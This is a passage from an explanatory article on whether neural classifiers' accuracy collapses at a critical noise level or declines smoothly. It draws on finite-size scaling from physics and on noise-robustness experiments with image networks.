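# Sharp or gradual loss of accuracy under input noise, and what it shows about sudden changes in AI capability

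## Classifiers, input noise, and the difference between a steep curve and a critical transition

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as images, into a fixed set of categories. Random noise in the inputs causes it to make more mistakes, and with enough noise it does no better than guessing. Researchers disagree about how accuracy falls as noise increases. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, describe the fall as a critical transition at a particular noise level, comparable to phase transitions in physics. Other theory and data suggest a smooth decline with no such transition. There is a similar dispute about language models, because some researchers think their abilities appear abruptly as the models grow. The question is what evidence would distinguish a critical transition from a curve that is merely steep, and how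 much the answer for noisy inputs can contribute to the dispute about language models.

### Accuracy and chance level

A classifier takes an input, computes a score for each of K classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. Its accuracy is the share of test items it labels correctly. Each item counts as 1 or 0, so a correct label counts the same whether its score is slightly or far above the next highest.

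The chance level is the accuracy of guessing, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. It is 10% for the ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. It is 6.25% for the sixteen everyday categories (dog, car, chair and so on) that Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues used to compare people with machines in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018).

A classifier can score at chance level without guessing at random. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152, an image network, labelled almost everything "bottle" once the noise was strong. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each of K classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 1/K of the time, the same as random guessing on average. Chance-level accuracy under noise therefore shows that the labels no longer track the pictures, but not how the network is choosing them.

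### How noise enters an image

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, often from 0 for black to 255 for white. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Noise with a small σ looks like film grain, while noise with a large σ hides the picture.

Large values of σ cause a practical problem, because they push many pixels below 0 or above 255. In 2024 Seidler and Abel, in *Transition of Model Performance in Dependence of the Amount of Data Corruption*, got round this with a recipe from diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. The recipe fades the picture while it adds the noise:

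noisy image = μ × original + σ × Gaussian noise, with μ² + σ² = 1.

If the original picture has mean zero and variance one, so does the noisy version at every noise level. Seidler and Abel measure the corruption by the noise-to-signal ratio, κ = σ/μ. At κ = 1 the noise and the picture have equal strength, and κ has no upper limit. The three noisy letters they print as examples have κ values of 46, 134 and 871.

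Pixel replacement instead discards the values of some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replace each pixel, with probability p, with a random shade of grey. As p rises from 0 to 1, the image goes from clean to pure noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which Geirhos and colleagues used at levels up to 95%, is the variant in which the replacement is always black or white.

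Tahmassebpur and colleagues also use p for an additive mix, (1 − p) × image + p × noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, κ for this mix is p/(1 − p), so the three scales are easy to compare.

| p in the additive mix | κ | σ in the diffusion recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.970 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.994 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99995 |

Moving from κ = 9 to κ = 99 makes the noise eleven times stronger relative to the picture, yet σ barely changes.

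Accuracy curves can also differ greatly depending on whether the noise is added at test time or during training. Test-time noise corrupts the inputs to a trained model. Training-time noise corrupts the examples from which the model learns, usually with the labels left correct. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained small networks on images with replacement noise and then tested them on clean images, accuracy was still about 70% or higher at p = 0.8 on all three of their datasets, and it collapsed towards 10% only near p = 1. A model can average out the noise over thousands of training examples, whereas a trained classifier given one noisy image can average only over the pixels of that image.

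Accuracy also depends on how well the noise in training matches the noise at test time. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on images with uniform noise, and it beat human observers on new images with the same noise. Another network, trained on salt-and-pepper noise, fell to chance level on uniform noise, although people see little difference between the two. Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the training and test corruption levels independently and found that the best training level was about the same as the test level. The noise level at which accuracy falls therefore depends on the training data, the network and the test, not only on the images. Comparisons between studies need to account for these differences. For example, Seidler and Abel trained on noisy data in 2024 but added the noise at test time in 2025.

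### Three meanings of "sharp"

The transition width is the range of noise over which accuracy falls between two chosen levels, such as 90% and 10% of the way up from chance to the best accuracy. A *steep curve* has a small transition width. Steepness describes a single system, plotted with a particular choice of horizontal axis.

The other two terms describe what happens to a family of curves as the system grows. The system's size might mean the number of atoms in a crystal, links in a grid or parameters in a network.

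- In a *crossover* the curve keeps a finite width however large the system becomes, and the limiting curve is smooth.
- In a *critical transition* the limiting curve has a true jump or some other singularity (a kink, say, or a point where the slope becomes infinite) at a fixed value of the control variable.

No finite system has a true singularity. *Lattice QCD* (2014), a physics review, states that phase transitions generically appear only in infinite volume. The steepness of a single curve measured on one network therefore doesn't settle whether it reflects a critical transition or is just a steep curve.

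### An example with an exact formula

*A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (Altarelli, Monasson and colleagues, 2008) presents a simple example of a critical transition. Given M random points on a sphere in N-dimensional space, the problem is to find a flat cut through the centre that leaves all the points on one side. Such a cut nearly always exists when there are few points, and nearly never when there are many. Each point acts as a constraint on the cut, and the control variable is the number of constraints per dimension, α = M/N.

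Thomas Cover found the probability of success exactly. For M no smaller than N it is

P(N, M) = [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, N−1)] / 2^(M−1),

where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b things out of a. This happens to be the probability that M − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads, and the coin makes the rest easy to see.

When M = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of "at most N − 1 heads" and "at most N − 1 tails" must happen. The two are equally likely by symmetry, so each has probability exactly 1/2. This holds for every N, so the curves for all sizes cross at α = 2.

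The narrowing comes from the scatter of coin tosses. M − 1 tosses give about M/2 heads, with a typical deviation of about √M/2. As the puzzle grows, the deviation grows like √N while the numbers being compared grow like N, so the relative uncertainty shrinks like 1/√N. The range of α over which P falls from 90% to 10% is roughly 3.6/√N, or about 1.6 for N = 5, 0.8 for N = 20, 0.36 for N = 100 and 0.036 for N = 10,000. In the limit of large N, P is 1 everywhere below α = 2 and 0 everywhere above it, so the critical transition is real even though the drop is gradual at every finite N.

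Percolation, the standard example in physics, behaves similarly. Each link of a square grid is kept with probability p and erased otherwise. Duminil-Copin (2018), in *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, explains that on an infinite grid the probability of an infinite connected cluster is 0 for p below 1/2 and 1 for p above it. On a finite grid, the corresponding measure is the probability that a connected path crosses a rectangle from left to right. *The critical probability for random Voronoi percolation in the plane is 1/2* notes that for a rectangle of n + 1 by n points at p = 1/2, this probability is exactly 1/2 for every n, so here too the curves for all sizes share a point.

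Duminil-Copin's lectures also explain the steepness. For a yes-or-no property that adding links can never undo, the slope of its probability equals the sum, over all links, of the chance that flipping that link alone would change the answer. The slope can grow without limit only if the outcome depends on a growing number of links, so a property that depends on a fixed number of links has no sharp threshold.

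As the lectures explain, mathematicians call a threshold sharp when the window of change around some point p_n shrinks to nothing as n grows, even if p_n itself moves. For example, a random network of n nodes becomes connected at a link probability of about (log n)/n, which approaches zero. For classifiers, then, a narrowing window is not quite enough for a critical transition in the sense used here. Its location must also approach a fixed value, at least after a sensible choice of variable.

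### Tests that compare several sizes

Finite-size scaling means repeating a measurement at increasing sizes and seeing how the curves change. It offers several checks, but none is decisive alone.

The most direct test is to plot the transition width against size, with both axes logarithmic. If the width shrinks as a power of size, the points fall on a straight line that keeps descending (in Cover's puzzle the power is −1/2). In a crossover, the line levels off. However, a line that descends all the way to the largest system anyone can test might still level off just beyond it.

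A critical transition can also occur without a jump. In percolation, the share of the infinite grid that belongs to the infinite cluster rises continuously from zero once p passes the critical point, so the range of p over which the share goes from 10% to 90% keeps a nonzero width even in the infinite system. As a finite grid grows, only the rounded corner of the curve at the critical point sharpens. A width that doesn't shrink as the system grows rules out a jump at that point, but it doesn't by itself rule out a gentler singularity.

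Curves for different sizes should also cross at a common point, though in real data they do so less exactly than in Cover's formula. Ciepłucha, Utnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Lower limit of percolation threshold on a square lattice with complex neighborhoods*, simulated grids from 128 to 4,096 sites on a side, with 100,000 random realisations of each, and report that the curves seldom meet at exactly one point. They instead use the value of p at which the curves lie closest together, which locates their thresholds to within 0.00001. A slightly inexact crossing is therefore consistent with a critical transition, provided that the crossings converge as the sizes increase. Even an exact crossing is only weak evidence for a critical transition, since two smooth curves of different steepness will often cross somewhere.

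Collapse onto a single curve is a more demanding check. Near a critical point, theory predicts that a measured quantity F in a system of size L has the form

F(L) = L^(−λ) f((T − Tc) L^(1/ν)).

Here T is the control variable (temperature, or the amount of noise), Tc is its critical value, λ and ν are fixed exponents, and f is the same function for all sizes. Multiplying each curve's height by L^λ and its horizontal distance from Tc by L^(1/ν) should make all the curves lie on top of one another. For Cover's puzzle, L is N, λ is 0, ν is 2 and f is the tail of a bell curve. For the largest cluster in two-dimensional percolation, Ciepłucha and colleagues use the known values λ = 5/48 and 1/ν = 3/4. Because λ isn't zero there, the curves share a crossing point only after the vertical rescaling.

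Percolation researchers know the exponents in advance. Someone studying a new system has to fit Tc, λ and ν together, and three adjustable numbers can make many families of curves look alike. The best-looking collapse can misplace a real transition, as happened with random satisfiability. In this problem, which Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues describe in *2+p-SAT*, a computer draws random logical clauses, each linking K true-or-false variables, and checks whether any assignment satisfies them all. For K = 3, the answer flips from almost always yes to almost always no at about 4.27 clauses per variable. But in the experiments of *What makes a phase transition?* (2010), on fairly small formulas, the curves collapsed much better around 4.12 than around the accepted 4.267, a difference of more than 3%.

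To support a critical transition, a collapse must also involve horizontal rescaling. If curves for different sizes coincide without it, then 1/ν is zero, the width doesn't shrink with size, and the overlap is evidence for a crossover.

Another check is to measure fluctuations, because distant parts of a system begin to vary together near a critical transition. The distance over which they do so, called the correlation length, grows, and so do many measures of fluctuation and response. A crossover can also produce a peak in these quantities, so the test is how the peak changes with the size of the system. For example, in a simplified theory that contains only the force between quarks, the peak grows in proportion to the volume, as expected for a discontinuous transition. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*,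 did the calculation with quarks of realistic mass. The height of the peak didn't change when they increased the volume by up to eight times, whereas a discontinuous transition would have made it eight times higher. They concluded that the early universe passed from free quarks to protons and neutrons by a crossover, which is a rapid change with no jump.

A natural measure of fluctuation in classifiers is how much accuracy varies between training runs that differ only in their random choices. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that this variation peaks at an intermediate noise level, and they attribute the peak to accuracy scoring each answer as either right or wrong. A peak is therefore weak evidence of a critical transition unless it grows with network size.

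The usual sign of a *discontinuous* transition is a distribution with two peaks. At its boiling point water can be liquid or vapour but nothing in between, so repeated snapshots of such a system fall into two groups. Pelissetto and Vicari (2020), in *Three-dimensional monopole-free CP(N-1) models*, looked for this sign in a family of magnet-like models. In one of them, the ratio of peak height to the valley between the peaks was barely above 1 on a lattice of side 24, about 1.2 at side 32 and 1.4 at side 48. This growth identifies the transition as discontinuous. The Ising model, the textbook magnet, has a continuous transition and can also show two peaks, but their ratio to the valley stays constant in large systems. *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* makes the same point, that two peaks at a few sizes are not enough to show that a transition is discontinuous. Pelissetto and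 Vicari studied another model in their family up to side 80 and still could not tell whether its transition was continuous or discontinuous.

The relevant distribution for a classifier is its accuracy over repeated runs. Results on single test items don't help, because the classifier gets each one either right or wrong at every noise level, so the results always fall into two groups.

Whether a transition counts as discontinuous can also depend on the choice of quantity, because one quantity can jump while another in the same system changes continuously. In random satisfiability, the probability of a solution becomes a step for both K = 2 and K = 3. Monasson and colleagues also studied the share of variables that have the same value in every best assignment. At the threshold, this share grows smoothly from zero for K = 2 but jumps to about one half for K = 3.

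### Relabelling the noise axis

The amount of noise has no single natural scale. Researchers may plot accuracy against σ, κ, the logarithm of κ, or p. If each scale is a smooth increasing function of the others, the plots contain the same information, but they can look very different.

Suppose x is one measure of noise and u = h(x) is another. The slope of the curve on the new axis is the old slope divided by h′(x), the local rate of stretching, so the choice of h can make any part of a smooth curve arbitrarily steep or flat. In their 2025 paper, Seidler and Abel plot accuracy against the step number of the diffusion recipe. With their settings, κ is about 2.7 at step 1,000, about 60 at step 2,000 and close to 10,000 at step 3,000, so a decline spread over a twentyfold increase in κ can take up only a modest part of the axis. The shape of the replacement-noise curves of Tahmassebpur and colleagues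 also depends on the axis. They look flat with a sharp drop at the right-hand edge when plotted against p, but when they are plotted against p/(1 − p), the flat part ends at about 4 and the drop becomes a tail that extends to infinity.

A true jump remains a jump after relabelling. If accuracy drops from 60% to 20% at some x, it drops by the same amount at the corresponding u, because relabelling moves points only sideways. A smooth curve also stays smooth under a smooth relabelling. The scaling tests still apply. Curves that cross at a common point still do, and a width that shrinks to zero around a fixed point still shrinks to zero after being multiplied by h′ at that point.

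Two conditions apply. First, the relabelling must be the same for every size. If Cover's puzzle is plotted against M instead of M/N, the width becomes 3.6√N, which grows with N, and the midpoint goes to infinity. Second, the critical point must not lie at an end of the scale where h breaks down, as κ does when p reaches 1. This condition is easy to miss. If larger networks tolerate ever larger κ, their curves on a p axis are squeezed into a small interval just below p = 1 and seem to narrow, even if on a logarithmic κ axis they only shift to the right without changing shape.

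For the same reason, neither a good sigmoid fit nor the smoothness of the fitted curve can show whether a transition is critical. A sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, often describes the fall of accuracy with noise very well. Seidler and Abel (2024) correctly point out that a finite physical system shows a sigmoid where the infinite one would have a discontinuity, as in Cover's puzzle at N = 100. But a crossover can follow a sigmoid just as closely. The useful number is the width of the fitted curve, measured on one fixed noise scale for networks of many sizes.

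## Why a single noisy decision usually degrades smoothly

For simple classifiers, a short calculation gives the transition width, which provides a baseline for judging measured curves. A linear classifier with two classes treats each image as a point with one coordinate per pixel, so a 28 by 28 greyscale picture is a point in 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space with a flat boundary and assigns a different label to each side. The margin m of a correctly labelled image is its distance from the boundary.

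Gaussian noise moves the point in a random direction, and the label changes only if the noise carries the point more than m towards the boundary. The noise has the same spread σ in every direction, including the one perpendicular to the boundary. The share of noisy copies that keep the right label is therefore

accuracy = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

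When the noise is a third of the margin (m/σ = 3), accuracy is 0.999. When noise and margin are equal it is 0.84, and at m/σ = 0.3 it is 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. The curve is almost flat at first, because an error needs a noise value more than three standard deviations out. It then falls and ends in a long tail, where the excess over chance is about 0.4 m/σ, so doubling the noise halves it. Accuracy goes from 90% to 10% of the way between chance and its best value as σ rises from 0.61m to about 8m, a thirteenfold range. The formula has no special noise level, although on many plots the curve would look like a plateau followed by a collapse.

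### Why more pixels do not sharpen the curve

The number of pixels n doesn't appear in Φ(m/σ), even though the total length of the noise grows with it, roughly as σ√n. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. A linear classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 must have its boundary 0.23 from the original point. In three dimensions, this noise typically moves the point by 0.17. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it moves the point by 5.54. That is 24 times the distance to the boundary, yet the label still changes only 1% of the time, because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

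Dimension does matter if the total length of the noise stays fixed while n grows. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider a point at distance ε from a flat boundary and random displacements of length at most δ. They prove that the chance of crossing is no more than

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

This bound shrinks exponentially with n, but the fall in accuracy does not get sharper when δ is much larger than ε. The bound is then close to ½ exp(−nε²/2δ²), so it depends on n and δ only through √n/δ. With four times as many pixels, the same bound holds for noise of twice the total length, and on a logarithmic axis the curve moves sideways without changing shape. The same happens if the extra pixels carry extra evidence. If each pixel separates the two classes by the same small amount, the margin grows like √n and the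 whole curve moves to higher σ, but the fall still takes a thirteenfold range of noise.

This argument depends on the boundary being flat. If a classifier instead gave the right label only within some distance r of the clean image, in every direction, the total length of the noise would decide the outcome. In high dimensions that length hardly varies. For an image of 3,072 numbers, it is 55.4σ, give or take 0.7σ. Accuracy would drop from 90% to 10% as σ rose by only about 3%, and that percentage would shrink like 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grew. So high dimension doesn't guarantee a gradual decline. A classifier that reacted to the amount of noise, whatever the picture, could fail on all its images at nearly the same σ.

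Ford and colleagues tested whether the boundary is flat around real images. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used a gradient-guided search to find the nearest misclassified image. If the boundary is flat, this image should lie 2.33σ away. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories), most images lay close to the prediction. The agreement was loose for individual images. In one CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081 and the search found one at 0.159. One exception was an MNIST network trained to resist deliberate attacks, which earlier work suggests had learned to threshold its input pixels. The test covers only the start of the fall in accuracy, where 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, so it's weaker evidence about what happens near chance level.

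The networks that Sutton and colleagues tested failed at lower noise than the simple formula predicts, though the failures still built up over a several-fold range of noise. The researchers trained the networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found, for each image, a small deliberate change that flipped the label. They then drew 2,000 random changes per image, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the deliberate one. At least one random change flipped the label for 0.17% of vulnerable test images when the limit was twice the deliberate change's length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. A flat boundary at the distance they found would give flips for only about 3 images in 100,000 at ten times. One possible explanation is that the search missed nearer errors, since a boundary 1.6 times closer would give about 41%. Another is that the boundaries are curved.

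### More than two classes

With K classes, the right class has to beat K − 1 rivals. Suppose that each score receives independent Gaussian noise of the same size, and that the true class leads every rival by the same amount before the noise. Let a be this lead divided by the standard deviation of the noise in each score. If the noisy score of the true class is x, any one rival falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(K−1). Averaging over x gives

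accuracy = ∫ φ(x − a) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At a = 0 this equals 1/K, the chance level.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe judgements about faint stimuli. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives a general version for picking out the one interval in m that contains a signal. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) derives the two-choice case, Φ(a/√2), which is the flat-boundary curve again. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent noises has √2 times the spread of each.

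The midpoint depends on the highest score the rivals are likely to reach. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tabulates, for a different purpose, the average maximum of several normally distributed numbers, which is 1.485 for nine numbers. Ten classes means nine rivals, so accuracy passes 50% at a lead of about 1.5. With a thousand classes the lead only has to be about 3.2, because the expected maximum grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of classes.

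The scatter around that midpoint hardly changes as K grows. The true class's noise contributes a standard deviation of 1 whatever K is, and the maximum of the rivals varies less as their number grows. Because a is inversely proportional to the noise, a nearly constant scatter around a rising midpoint means that accuracy falls over a narrower range of noise, relative to the noise level at the midpoint.

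| Classes K | Lead a at 50% accuracy | Scatter in a | Noise at end of fall ÷ noise at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (chance level) | 1.41 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.06 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.03 | 1.7 |

The start and end of the fall are again 90% and 10% of the way from chance to the best accuracy. A thousand-class test can thus have a much steeper curve than a ten-class test with no difference in mechanism. Only the number of classes produces this narrowing. A larger network trained on the same thousand categories still has K = 1,000. It may have larger leads, which would move its curve to higher noise, but the formula gives no reason for the curve to become relatively narrower. (Error-correcting codes are different, because there the number of possible messages itself grows without limit.)

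The assumption of unbiased noise is often wrong. Many image networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Noise raises this maximum on average. According to Kim and colleagues, noise with standard deviation 1 adds 1.03 to the maximum of four equal values and 1.49 to the maximum of nine. Shifts like these can bias a network towards one answer.

In the two-class case, a push of c noise units towards one class changes that class's accuracy to Φ(m/σ + c) and the other's to Φ(m/σ − c). Under very strong noise, the average accuracy over both classes is still 50%, but one class is above 50% and the other below. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows an extreme case in models that answer questions about images. As the noise increased, the models switched from "Yes" to "No". The right answer was "Yes", so their accuracy fell towards 0 instead of 50%. ResNet-152's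 tendency to label everything a bottle is a similar bias.

A moderate bias keeps the curve smooth, but a large one could make it steep, because Φ(m/σ − c) falls around σ = m/c with a relative width of roughly 1/c. A large bias might arise if small shifts in many parts of a network add up while their random fluctuations cancel. An ordinary network could plausibly behave like the spherical example in this way, at least on images with similar margins.

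### Images have different margins

So far every image has had the same margin, but in a real test set some images are far from the boundary and others are close to it. On a logarithmic noise axis, each image's curve Φ(m/σ) has the same shape and sits further right if its margin is larger. The accuracy of the whole test set is the average of these curves, so it falls over a wider range of noise than any one of them. If we treat each curve's drop as a distribution over log σ, the variance of the average curve is the variance of a single image's curve plus the variance of log m across images.

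There is also a convenient formula that includes images the classifier gets wrong even without noise. Give these images negative margins, and suppose that the margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

accuracy = Φ(μ / √(s² + σ²)).

With a clean accuracy of 95%, the fall now takes a nineteenfold range of noise, compared with thirteenfold for identical margins.

Ford and colleagues' data suggest that images fail at widely different noise levels. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 and measured how often it misclassified noisy copies of each test image. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000, so the other 60% almost never failed. Yet networks trained and tested at nearby noise levels had error rates of 9.6% (σ = 0.075) and 22.5% (σ = 0.15), so a large minority of images must have accounted for nearly all the errors.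 Accuracy on a whole test set would collapse suddenly only if each image failed over a narrow range of noise and nearly all images failed at about the same level.

### Noise in the training images

Noise during training needs a separate calculation because the network can combine many noisy examples. Tahmassebpur and colleagues did this calculation for infinitely wide networks, whose training reduces to a solvable linear algebra problem. They found that as the corruption level p approaches 1, the network becomes a centroid classifier. It compares a test image with the average clean training image of each class, relative to the average over all classes, and picks the class with the greatest overlap. The rule is the same for networks of any depth and for a wide range of noise distributions and activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside a network).

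It may seem odd that a network trained only on corrupted images ends up using clean averages. The reason is that averaging removes noise. Let N be the number of training images, C the number of classes and d the number of pixels. Each corrupted image contains a fraction 1 − p of the original. Averaging the N/C images of one class keeps this fraction and reduces the noise by a factor of √(N/C). Comparing the result with a test image averages over d pixels as well, for a further factor of √d. In terms of power, the signal-to-noise ratio is then

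SNR ~ (1 − p)² d N/C.

To test the law, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained wide networks on 1,000 to 4,000 MNIST digits at p = 0.97, and enlarged the images from 28 by 28 up to 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging a digit adds no detail, but every new pixel gets its own independent noise, so there is more to average over. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the measured SNR against N × d was 1.03, compared with a predicted slope of 1.

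That experiment kept p and the number of classes fixed, so it didn't test the (1 − p)² factor. Other results in the same work support the factor less directly. The researchers fitted three constants at p = 0.97 and used them to predict accuracy on clean test images from p = 0.90 to 1.00. The predictions matched the results on all three datasets and visibly departed from them only below about p = 0.9.

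The law helps explain why the small networks described earlier collapsed only near p = 1, since they had 5,421 training images per class to average over. When d and C are fixed, the law predicts that accuracy depends on p and N only through (1 − p)√N, so a hundred times as many images give the same accuracy with a tenth of the surviving signal. For example, if accuracy falls between p = 0.95 and p = 0.995 with some starting amount of data, it would fall between p = 0.995 and p = 0.9995 with a hundred times as much.

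| Training images | Fall begins at p | Fall ends at p | Width in p | Width in log₁₀(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 100N | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.0045 | 1 |
| 10,000N | 0.9995 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 1 |

The fall in accuracy keeps getting narrower on a linear p axis, but on a logarithmic axis of 1 − p it shifts without narrowing. The narrowing is the end-of-scale effect described earlier, not a sign of a critical noise level. Extrapolating to very large N is uncertain because the theory's leading formula is most reliable for moderate amounts of data.

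### Measured curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, added noise to the inputs of trained networks in steps of 0.01, from σ = 0 to σ = 1, where σ is relative to each input feature's standard deviation. They recorded the Brier score, a continuous measure of the squared error in the predicted class probabilities. Their curves show the level that this error stays below with 95% probability, divided by the error on clean inputs.

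They fitted the results with the Gompertz function, a lopsided S-curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (A − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here d and A are the lower and upper limits of the error, c is the noise level at which the error grows fastest, and b sets the steepness. For an MNIST network with noise in every pixel, b was 4.54, c was 0.40 and the upper limit was 31 times the clean error. The fit explained 99.9% of the variation. Adding noise to only a random quarter of the pixels raised c to 0.72.

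A Gompertz curve rises from 10% to 90% of its range over a distance of 3.08/b. For the MNIST network, this distance is 0.68, from σ = 0.22 to 0.89. For networks that diagnose heart disease and breast cancer from tables of clinical measurements, it is 1.1 and 2.4. Both of these rises extend beyond σ = 1, so the upper part of each curve is extrapolated. The measured rises are broad, but they describe probability errors, and the networks' accuracy could follow a somewhat different curve.

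Direct measurements of accuracy also show gradual declines. Ford and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of several noise levels and tested each network at its own level. Accuracy fell almost linearly, from 75.9% without noise to 73.9%, 70.9%, 65.2%, 59.7% and 54.0% at σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Because each network had adapted to its noise level, these results probably understate how fast any one network would lose accuracy as noise increased. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested each of their MNIST networks at 81 levels of replacement noise, and accuracy fell steadily as test noise increased, whatever the training noise.

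*Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports current models' accuracy on spatial and physical reasoning about images at three levels of visual grain. Results for four of its ten models appear here.

| Model | σ = 0 | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
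| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |

Across all ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points from clean images to the strongest noise. Claude Opus 5 lost the most, at 6.1 points, and no model lost more than 3.9 points between neighbouring noise levels. The formulas predict this gradual loss for weak noise, but these data would not show a steep fall at stronger noise. Even the strongest noise tested, σ = 40 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, leaves most pictures easily recognisable.

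Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained ImageNet models under much stronger noise, with a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the full brightness range. Their results include a series of vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) that differ in size but share a patch size, resolution and training recipe. The smallest network's accuracy dropped from 75.5% to 40.3%. The next three dropped from 81.4% to 62.4%, from 84.5% to 71.2% and from 85.8% to 76.6%. Larger networks tolerated the noise better, which would be expected if their curves lie further to the right. Because the tests used only one band of noise, we can't tell whether the curves also become narrower.

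The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. In *HOLE* (2025), Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.5% to 63.0%, while a vision transformer lost 4.5 points and scored 91.5%. Setting 10% of the pixels to black or white reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.0%, which is chance level, and the transformer's to 62.0%. Without measurements at 2% or 5% of pixels, the ResNet-50's fall to chance could equally be a sudden collapse or the end of a gradual decline.

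Image processing can make noise seem more harmful than it is. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with noise on the most severe Gaussian noise in a standard benchmark. It scored 57% on noisy images they generated directly, but only 10% on the published files, which contain the same noise after JPEG compression. The two versions are hard to tell apart by eye.

Older comparisons between models and people are now a poor guide to where model accuracy falls. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that people handled most kinds of noise much better than standard networks. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision models now match or beat people on a range of synthetic distortions, although people still outperform most models on some of them.

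None of these studies provides the comparison across sizes needed to test for a critical transition. Levene and Harris report finely spaced curves for only one network size per dataset. Kim and colleagues cover many sizes but only one band of noise.

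## The experiments that reported a critical noise level

Seidler and Abel compared networks of many sizes in 2024 and again in 2025. Both studies start from an analogy with magnets. A magnet contains many atomic spins, each pointing up or down, and its magnetisation is their average. Heat flips spins at random, and above a critical temperature the magnetisation disappears. In the analogy, each test image is a spin (1 for a correct label, 0 or −1 for a wrong one), accuracy is the magnetisation and noise is the temperature. Seidler and Abel call the loss of accuracy the "cognition transition".

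The analogy with a magnet is incomplete because test images don't influence one another, whereas spins influence their neighbours and can therefore lose their alignment together. The size of a magnet is its number of spins, but the size of a network is its number of units or parameters, not the number of test images. Any collective effect would have to come from the units inside the network, which accuracy measures only indirectly. The 2024 study also describes the analogy as limited, but for a different reason: physical transitions arise from the motion of a system's parts, whereas the study measures the static performance of trained networks.

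In an early version of these experiments, *Using statistical mechanics to approach the optimal size of a network*, Abel and Seidler (2023) measured size by the amount of data. They tested a simple linear classifier on 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels, varied the number of digits, and tentatively reported a scaling exponent of 1/2, which they called "daring". An exponent of 1/2 for data need not involve a critical point, since in the averaging law of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, the noise ratio that a network can tolerate during training also grows as the square root of the number of training images.

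### Letters and digits with noise in the training data

The 2024 study used EMNIST, a set of 131,600 handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes, so random guessing gives about 2% accuracy. Each network had one hidden layer (a row of units between the pixels and the class scores) with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 units. Seidler and Abel added noise to the dataset and trained new networks at each noise level, so the test images were presumably as noisy as the training images. They ran each setting ten times with new noise and starting weights, for about 800 training runs.

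With little noise, the best test accuracy rose from about 0.2 with 2 hidden units to about 0.75 with 128, levelling off at around 64 units. As noise increased, accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve. A fitted sigmoid had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.82 for the smallest network and above 0.99 for the largest.

They then rescaled each network's accuracy to run from 0 to 1 and plotted it against the logarithm of κ, the noise-to-signal ratio. The curves for all seven sizes overlapped, and Seidler and Abel reasonably concluded that one family of functions describes the fall in accuracy at every size. But the curves overlapped without horizontal rescaling, which points to a crossover rather than a critical transition with a jump.

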